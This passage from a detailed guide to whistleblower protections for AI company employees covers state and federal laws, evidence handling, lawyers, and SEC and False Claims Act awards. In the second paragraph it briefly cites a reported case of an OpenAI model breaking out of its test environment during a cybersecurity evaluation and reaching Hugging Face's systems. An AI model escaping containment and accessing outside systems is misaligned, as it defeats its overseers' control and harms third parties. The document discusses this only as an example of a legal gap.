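Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in June 2024, in an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments: no agreements that forbid criticism over risks; an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body; a culture of open criticism; and no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed.

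The letter's signers accepted that workers should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous internal process exists, should use it first. They wanted freedom to go public mainly because they thought no such process existed.

Commitments of this kind depend on a company's goodwill, so attention moved to legislation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates a gap in current law with the case of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the paper, if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected the warning.

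### What the state AI laws add

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some of these warnings since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not retaliate against a covered employee, meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

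SB 53 protects disclosures about two subjects. The first is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Sayidali and colleagues criticize this threshold as too high, and it would probably have excluded a warning about the Hugging Face incident. The second subject, which they leave out, is any violation of SB 53 itself.

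That second subject matters for the missing test, because the act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. So if a large developer promised the test in its published framework, skipping it is now probably illegal. Because that would violate a state statute, section 1102.5 would protect any employee in California who reported it to the authorities or a manager, including people outside the safety team. "No law was broken" now applies to fewer cases than it did when the thirteen employees wrote their letter.

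Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This resembles part of what the letter asked for, although reports go to the company rather than to an independent body.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes duties on developers but leaves retaliation to the state's general labor law. Since 2022, that law has protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone broke a law, and it covers former employees and independent contractors. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315, also effective in January 2027, but workers there needn't depend on it because the state's general Whistleblower Act has had a similar danger standard since January 2025. Sayidali and colleagues say that most state laws require a violation and name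 only New York as an exception, but they should have added Illinois. An engineer who can't point to a violation may therefore be better protected in New York or Illinois than in California.

### The federal bill

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators proposed a national version in the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect reports of security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. According to CongressDocket's summary, employees and independent contractors could report to regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor. The bill does not cover reports to journalists. Workers who faced retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court after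 180 days without a final decision. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay.

Twenty-two groups endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, still listed the bill's May 2025 referral to that committee as the latest action. Also in June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. Congress often finishes the defense bill in December, so a lawyer should check the final text.

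By contrast, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, combines whistleblower protections with a clause that would restrict state AI laws for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Workers who rely on SB 53 have reason to read that clause closely. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

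### Objections to wider protection

Employers have reason to worry, because a warning about a dangerous model may contain trade secrets, a security flaw that attackers could use, or test results that would help someone build a weapon. Every additional recipient adds to the risk. That risk is a serious objection to a general right to go to the press, but a weaker one to the Senate bill, which protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, although a busy congressional office is still a poor place to store the details of an unpatched vulnerability.

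Another objection is that "danger" is too vague. Companies can tell staff what the law forbids, but engineers on the same team may sincerely disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Courts have experience with this standard because it has protected federal employees for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), which concerned a police chief's warnings about reduced patrols, a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be, and didn't require a catastrophe. For AI, though, experts dispute both the likelihood and the timing of harm. Our engineer would also need to show more than the missing test, since an untested model isn't necessarily dangerous. Evidence that earlier versions had failed the same test would help considerably.

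Employers may also worry that a worker facing dismissal for other reasons will raise a safety concern to gain protection. It can be hard to tell which reason led to a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a new statute wouldn't settle that, but it would give both sides a forum and rules of proof.

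These objections apply more to allowing disclosure to certain recipients than to widening the range of conduct that people can report. A law that protects reports of lawful but dangerous conduct, and directs them to people who can keep them confidential, answers most of these objections.

### Lawsuits, visas and work abroad

A retaliation law limits what a company can do to a worker's job. It doesn't generally stop the company from suing for defamation, breach of contract or theft of documents. Some states have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are meant to exhaust a critic with legal costs. The Signals Network notes that a worker who defeats such a suit can recover legal fees in some states.

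The guide raises the question of whether whistleblowing could affect a worker's visa status but doesn't answer it. It can, because the status often depends on the job. Someone on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled tech workers, generally has up to 60 days after a dismissal to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A retaliation case takes far longer, and filing one doesn't extend the stay. These workers have good reason to consult an immigration lawyer before reporting.

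The Signals Network also warns that SEC protection may not reach people who work outside the United States. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to apply Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation protections to a Taiwanese employee of Siemens's Chinese subsidiary. The SEC can still pay awards to people abroad, so an engineer in London might qualify for an SEC award but have to rely on British law for protection against retaliation.

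### Taking documents

The guide's glossary is optimistic about documents. Workers who take company information to report a violation, and give it to the government or a lawyer, will "generally be protected" as long as they don't break into anything. The evidence chapter is more cautious and more accurate. Courts weigh the worker's reasons against the employer's interest in confidentiality, and The Signals Network reproduces six factors from Stephen Kohn's 2017 book:

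1. How the worker obtained the documents, and whether the worker had proper access to them.
2. Who saw them. Government investigators are better than coworkers and friends.
3. What they contained, and how strictly confidential it was.
4. Why the worker took them and handed them over.
5. What the employer's confidentiality policy required.
6. Whether the worker could have obtained the material without breaking that policy.

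These closely match the factors in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008). Niswander gave confidential claim files to the lawyers handling her pay discrimination case, but she still lost, largely because the files didn't support the claim about pay.

The factors favor restraint in the case of the missing test. A test schedule and an empty results log that the engineer uses every day are relevant, limited and easy to explain. A copy of the model's weights would prove nothing about the test and could expose the engineer to a trade secret suit or worse. Mary Inman advises using "a scalpel, not a hatchet". One of her clients got into trouble for downloading an entire database, and another faced criminal charges for stealing a boss's password.

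Inman advises workers not to pass documents exchanged between the company and its lawyers to their own attorney or to investigators, because this can force both off the case. The worker should instead describe the documents in general terms and let the attorney arrange for an outside lawyer to screen them. She also warns against deleting anything, including records that make the worker look bad. Often the worker doesn't need to take much, because investigators can subpoena the originals if they have a precise list of what exists and where the company keeps it.

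## Hiring a lawyer and reporting to the SEC

The Signals Network notes that one case may need several different lawyers. An engineer dealing with the skipped safety test could need a whistleblower reward lawyer for a tip to the SEC and an employment lawyer for a dismissal or an exit agreement. An engineer who has already copied company files may need a criminal defense or intellectual property lawyer first.

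### Finding and checking a lawyer

For employment problems, the guide first suggests the National Employment Lawyers Association, whose members represent workers. Tom Devine warns people to look for "employee lawyers" because lawyers who defend companies also practice employment law. For reward claims, Mary Inman says that any lawyer a worker hires should appear in The Anti-Fraud Coalition's directory. The directory is a useful filter, although membership shows a lawyer's field but not much about their skill. Support groups such as the Government Accountability Project also make referrals and know lawyers' track records.

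Ozoma adds that the lawyer should be licensed in the state where the claim is. This is essential for a lawsuit under state law, such as California's section 1102.5, but matters much less for an SEC tip, which a lawyer from any state can file.

The Signals Network offers thirteen questions for a first meeting with a lawyer. The fifth, about conflicts of interest, should come first because large tech companies hire many law firms. A worker can give the company's name and wait for the firm to check for conflicts before describing the problem. The worker can also ask whether the lawyer led the similar cases on the firm's website. If not, it may be better to approach the person who did.

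The worker should bring a prospective lawyer a short written summary of the misconduct, any reports already made and the available evidence, with a timeline that starts on the worker's date of hire. The summary can use bullet points and should include unhelpful facts, since the lawyer has to apply the law to what happened. What the worker tells a prospective lawyer stays confidential even if the lawyer is never hired.

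### Fees and free help

The guide takes its fee comparison from the 2011 book that Devine wrote with Tarek Maassarani. Under an hourly fee, the client pays only for time spent, but the lawyer has little reason to hurry. Clients can ask for an estimate and a ceiling that the lawyer may not exceed without written consent. A flat fee makes the price certain and suits a defined job, such as reviewing an exit agreement. It works badly for a long lawsuit because the lawyer earns nothing for extra work.

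With a contingency fee, the client owes no fee unless the case brings in money. The lawyer may lose interest if an easy settlement doesn't appear, so Devine and Maassarani suggest writing a minimum level of effort into the agreement. The Signals Network gives these typical shares:

- 30 to 33 percent of an award from a regulatory agency such as the SEC
- 40 percent of a False Claims Act reward
- 30 to 40 percent in an employment case

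The agreement should also specify who pays expenses if the case fails, and whether the lawyer deducts them before or after calculating the percentage fee. On a $1 million award with $50,000 in expenses and a 33 percent fee, the client keeps $636,500 if the lawyer deducts expenses first and $620,000 if the lawyer calculates the fee first. In False Claims Act cases and many retaliation cases, the losing company also has to pay the worker's legal fees, so the worker may want to ask whether the lawyer would keep that money on top of the percentage.

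Leah Judge of Constantine Cannon says that no lawyer handling whistleblower reward cases should charge by the hour. But contingency lawyers are paid a share of what the client recovers, so they need a case that is likely to produce a payment. An engineer who still has a job and wants to warn California's attorney general about a catastrophic risk can expect no award and has no lost wages to recover. That leaves an hourly fee, a flat fee or free help. If the engineer is dismissed, a contingency lawyer may be more willing to take the case, since back pay and legal fees are then at stake. A lawyer is therefore hardest to pay for before the first report, when advice is most useful.

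AI employees can get some free help. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, doesn't charge its clients. Psst.org, which started in 2024, offers tech workers legal support and an encrypted place to store information. The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps insiders at AI companies find support and ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential details. The law professor Lawrence Lessig represented signers of the "Right to Warn" letter for free. Any of these can turn down a case, and a worker with some savings may get an answer faster by paying for a single consultation.

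### From tip to award

The guide's timeline for an SEC report comes from Constantine Cannon:

1. Find a lawyer.
2. Prepare and file a tip, which takes from two weeks to several months. To qualify for an award, it must be on Form TCR, the SEC's "Tip, Complaint or Referral" form.
3. Give SEC lawyers an interview, usually one to four months after filing. If they aren't interested, this may never happen.
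4. Wait, for anything from a few weeks to several years, with further interviews if the investigation continues.
5. Watch for a "notice of covered action", which the SEC posts online when a case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million.
6. Apply for an award within 90 days of the notice.

The application usually comes at least three years after the tip. The 90-day application period starts when the SEC posts the notice, so the worker or the lawyer has to keep checking the SEC's website. After the worker applies, SEC staff make a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest. The commission then issues a final order, which the applicant can challenge in a federal appeals court.

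Devine and Maassarani point out that busy officials may read only a page of a complaint. A good tip therefore opens with a one-page summary, attaches copies of the few most important documents and suggests where investigators could find more. For the missing test, the whistleblower might attach the statement to investors and the empty results log, and name the system that stores the test schedule.

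A worker who expects to lose their job next week can file a short "placeholder" tip instead of spending months preparing a full one. The placeholder secures Dodd-Frank protection while the lawyer gathers details and documents to add later. It still has to be accurate, because the worker signs Form TCR under penalty of perjury.

Workers can file anonymously, but the guide is unclear about the conditions. It quotes Stephen Kohn as saying that employees can file "themselves or act through an attorney intermediary" without giving their names. Anyone can send the SEC an anonymous tip, but an anonymous whistleblower who wants an award must have a lawyer. The lawyer checks the worker's identity, keeps a signed copy of the form and submits the tip. The worker must reveal their identity to the SEC, but not to the public, before the SEC pays the award.

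If the SEC does nothing, the worker can't take over the case. The Signals Network suggests using journalists or Congress to draw attention to a neglected tip, while cooperating with the agency and not revealing anything its investigators have said. The worker's lawyer should approve this first.

### What an award is worth

A whistleblower can claim an award only if the SEC *orders* more than $1 million in sanctions, but the award is 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC *collects*. The SEC's report for fiscal 2025 describes a whistleblower who won an award for saving investigators a great deal of time but received no payment, because the SEC had not collected anything by the date of the order.

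If the SEC collects $10 million, the award is between $1 million and $3 million. A lawyer with a 33 percent share takes $330,000 to $990,000, which leaves the worker $670,000 to $2.01 million before costs and tax.

An award at the upper end is more likely than it seems because, since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if it expects the maximum award to be no more than $5 million. This covers cases in which the SEC collects up to about $16.7 million, including this one. The presumption doesn't apply if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. The SEC can also set it aside if the whistleblower gave only limited help or a maximum award would be against the public interest.

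For larger awards, the SEC weighs how significant the information was, how much the whistleblower helped and how strong its interest in the case is. Reporting internally can also raise the percentage. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for late reporting and four because the whistleblower had participated in the misconduct or profited from it. An engineer who signed a report saying that the missing test was done should discuss that report with a lawyer before filing. If several whistleblowers qualify in one case, they share a single award of 10 to 30 percent.

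The $1 million threshold for whistleblower awards is an obstacle in AI cases. In March 2024 the SEC penalized two investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI, but the penalties totaled only $400,000, so a whistleblower in either case would have received no award.

### How many people get paid

The SEC's award totals have changed a great deal since the guide's figures for fiscal 2020:

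| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards to individuals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $175 million | 39 | $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The 2026 figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), an article from the law firm Constantine LLP, formerly Constantine Cannon. Adding them to the SEC's earlier total of more than $2.2 billion brings the program's awards to about $2.4 billion.

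Tips have risen much faster, from about 6,900 in fiscal 2020 to about 27,000 in fiscal 2025. According to the SEC, two people sent roughly 12,000 of the 2025 tips, but even without those tips the number has more than doubled.

The ratio of 48 awards to 27,000 tips is 0.18 percent, but this isn't a success rate because the awards are mostly for tips from several years earlier. Many tips also concern matters outside the SEC's authority or cases too small for an award, and some people with a valid claim never apply.

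Decisions on award applications are more informative. In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people, nearly six for each person it paid. Sadoudi (2026), in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, calculates that about 15.6 percent of final orders granted an award that year, down from 34.5 percent in 2024. These rates don't predict a particular worker's chances either. They leave out every tip that never led to a successful case, and the denials include people with no real connection to the case they claimed to have helped. The SEC barred five claimants from the program in 2025 under its rules against frivolous claims.

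The SEC explains why it denies individual claims: the person came forward only after officials asked, the information wasn't original, investigators never used it, or the person never submitted it to the agency. It doesn't explain why the total awarded fell. Part of the explanation is that a few large awards make up much of any year's total. Two people shared about $98 million in 2024, and without their awards that year's total would have been about $157 million. Their awards account for only about half of the drop to $60 million.

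Awards were just as uneven in fiscal 2026. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reported that one person won more than $50 million in April. That award was almost a third of the year's total.

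Critics say the SEC has become less generous with whistleblower awards. Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026) complains that the SEC made almost no effort to publicize its 2025 results. Smoak calls the agency "more stingy" but thinks it still strongly supports the program. In August, Wang (2026) made a stronger claim in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, but her own totals seem to contradict it. She counted $88 million for 25 people, or about $3.5 million each, well above the 2025 average.

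Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, was more hopeful in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), partly because staff had recommended awards in 82 preliminary decisions. The rise to 65 awards in 2026 supports his view. All these law firms earn money from awards, so they have reason to complain when the SEC pays less, but also to keep potential clients interested.

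The larger worry for someone filing now is that the SEC is bringing fewer cases. It brought 22 percent fewer enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. The SEC (2026) reported 348 actions, with orders totaling $1.095 billion. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that such totals are not the best measure of enforcement, and the agency says it is concentrating on serious fraud and on charging individuals. That may be sensible for investors, but whistleblowers can share only in money that the SEC collects. Even if every dollar ordered in 2026 had come from a whistleblower's tip, the awards could not exceed about $330 million. Because awards take years, the effect of fewer cases may not appear until near the end of the decade.

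### Journalists, managers and the date of filing

In its table of options, The Signals Network tells workers that they can still report to the SEC after speaking to a journalist. However, they may lose the whistleblower award, as the D.C. Circuit's *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) shows.

Doe told the news media about misconduct at a large company. SEC staff read the reports and opened an investigation. A congressional committee contacted him within days, and the SEC contacted him some months later. He cooperated with both, but didn't file Form TCR until more than eleven months after the SEC first contacted him. The SEC used information that had come from him to win its case against the company, then refused him an award because he had not come forward "voluntarily".

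Under SEC rules, a worker has to submit the information before the SEC, Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general or certain other bodies ask about it, and cooperating willingly afterwards doesn't count. The appeals court upheld the denial on this point in April 2026. It rejected Doe's free speech argument because he could have told the SEC first, or told the SEC and the press at the same time.

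Doe won on a narrower issue. The SEC can waive its rules in the public interest, and it had rejected his waiver request in a footnote. The court found that explanation inadequate and sent the request back for reconsideration. In June the court declined to rehear the rest of the case. Kohn argued for Doe, and The Signals Network filed a brief supporting him. Both are main contributors to the guide, and they were trying to change the rule that makes its advice incomplete.

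The solution for an engineer who plans to talk to a reporter is to file Form TCR before the story appears. A worker who first goes voluntarily to one of the other listed authorities can still satisfy the voluntariness rule, but must also send the information to the SEC. A worker who phones the SEC must still file the form within 30 days of first providing the information.

Reporting to a manager before the SEC can also leave an employee without an award. In the D.C. Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), an employee complained internally, her company passed the allegations to the government, and the SEC recovered a penalty. She contacted the SEC only after that, and the court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay her.

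An internal report can count toward an award if the worker gives the SEC the same information within 120 days. The SEC then treats the tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report, which can keep the worker ahead of a later tipster. Jane Doe missed the deadline and failed to get a waiver. The D.C. Circuit noted that in the cases she cited, everyone who received a waiver had given the SEC information before it took action.

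The 120 days protect only the claim to an award, not the worker's job, so filing with the SEC first is still safer.

### The False Claims Act and other programs

If the company sold its untested model to a federal agency, the False Claims Act may offer the worker more than the SEC does. The worker files a lawsuit on the government's behalf and, if it succeeds, usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the Justice Department joins the case, or 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. The missing test must have mattered to the government's decision to pay, so a contract that expressly required the test is valuable evidence.

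The worker files the complaint in federal court under seal, which keeps it secret even from the company while the Justice Department investigates. The seal officially lasts 60 days, but judges often extend it for years. While the seal lasts, the worker can't tell a reporter about the lawsuit. In *State Farm v. Rigsby* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that breaking the seal doesn't automatically end a case, but a judge may still dismiss it. Kohn's first step for these cases is "Don't go public", and his fourth is to be the first person to file.

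If the Justice Department declines to join, the worker can continue the case alone, which the SEC program doesn't allow. The Signals Network warns that such cases succeed less often, and Kohn urges whistleblowers to find out why the government declined before they spend more money. The whistleblower's name usually becomes public when the court lifts the seal, so the guide is optimistic in suggesting that a worker can remain anonymous by hiring a lawyer.

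The act's protection against retaliation is broader than Dodd-Frank's. It covers employees, contractors and agents who try to stop a violation, including by complaining to a manager, even if they haven't filed a reward case. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and workers have three years to sue.

The reward provisions of the False Claims Act face a constitutional challenge. In September 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that a private whistleblower who sues for the United States exercises the power of a federal officer without a proper appointment. Several appeals courts had previously upheld such lawsuits, and the case went to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. A lawyer should check the status of the appeal before choosing where to file. Even if the challenge succeeds, the government could still bring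 its own cases, and the ban on retaliation doesn't depend on the part of the act that the judge struck down.

Other reward programs matter less to most AI employees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has rules very similar to the SEC's, and a single case can lead to very large awards. The CFTC made 15 awards totaling more than $158 million (Fuson, 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*). In November it paid another 14 people more than $11 million (Claims Journal, 2026, *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips*). The Internal Revenue Service pays for information about unpaid taxes, but its main program only covers cases with more than $2 million in dispute, and a preliminary decision takes six to ten years on the guide's timeline.

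The auto safety program is also relevant to engineers who work on self-driving cars. It rewards employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships. The guide calls the program underdeveloped because the Transportation Department had not yet written the rules, but the department finished them in December 2024.
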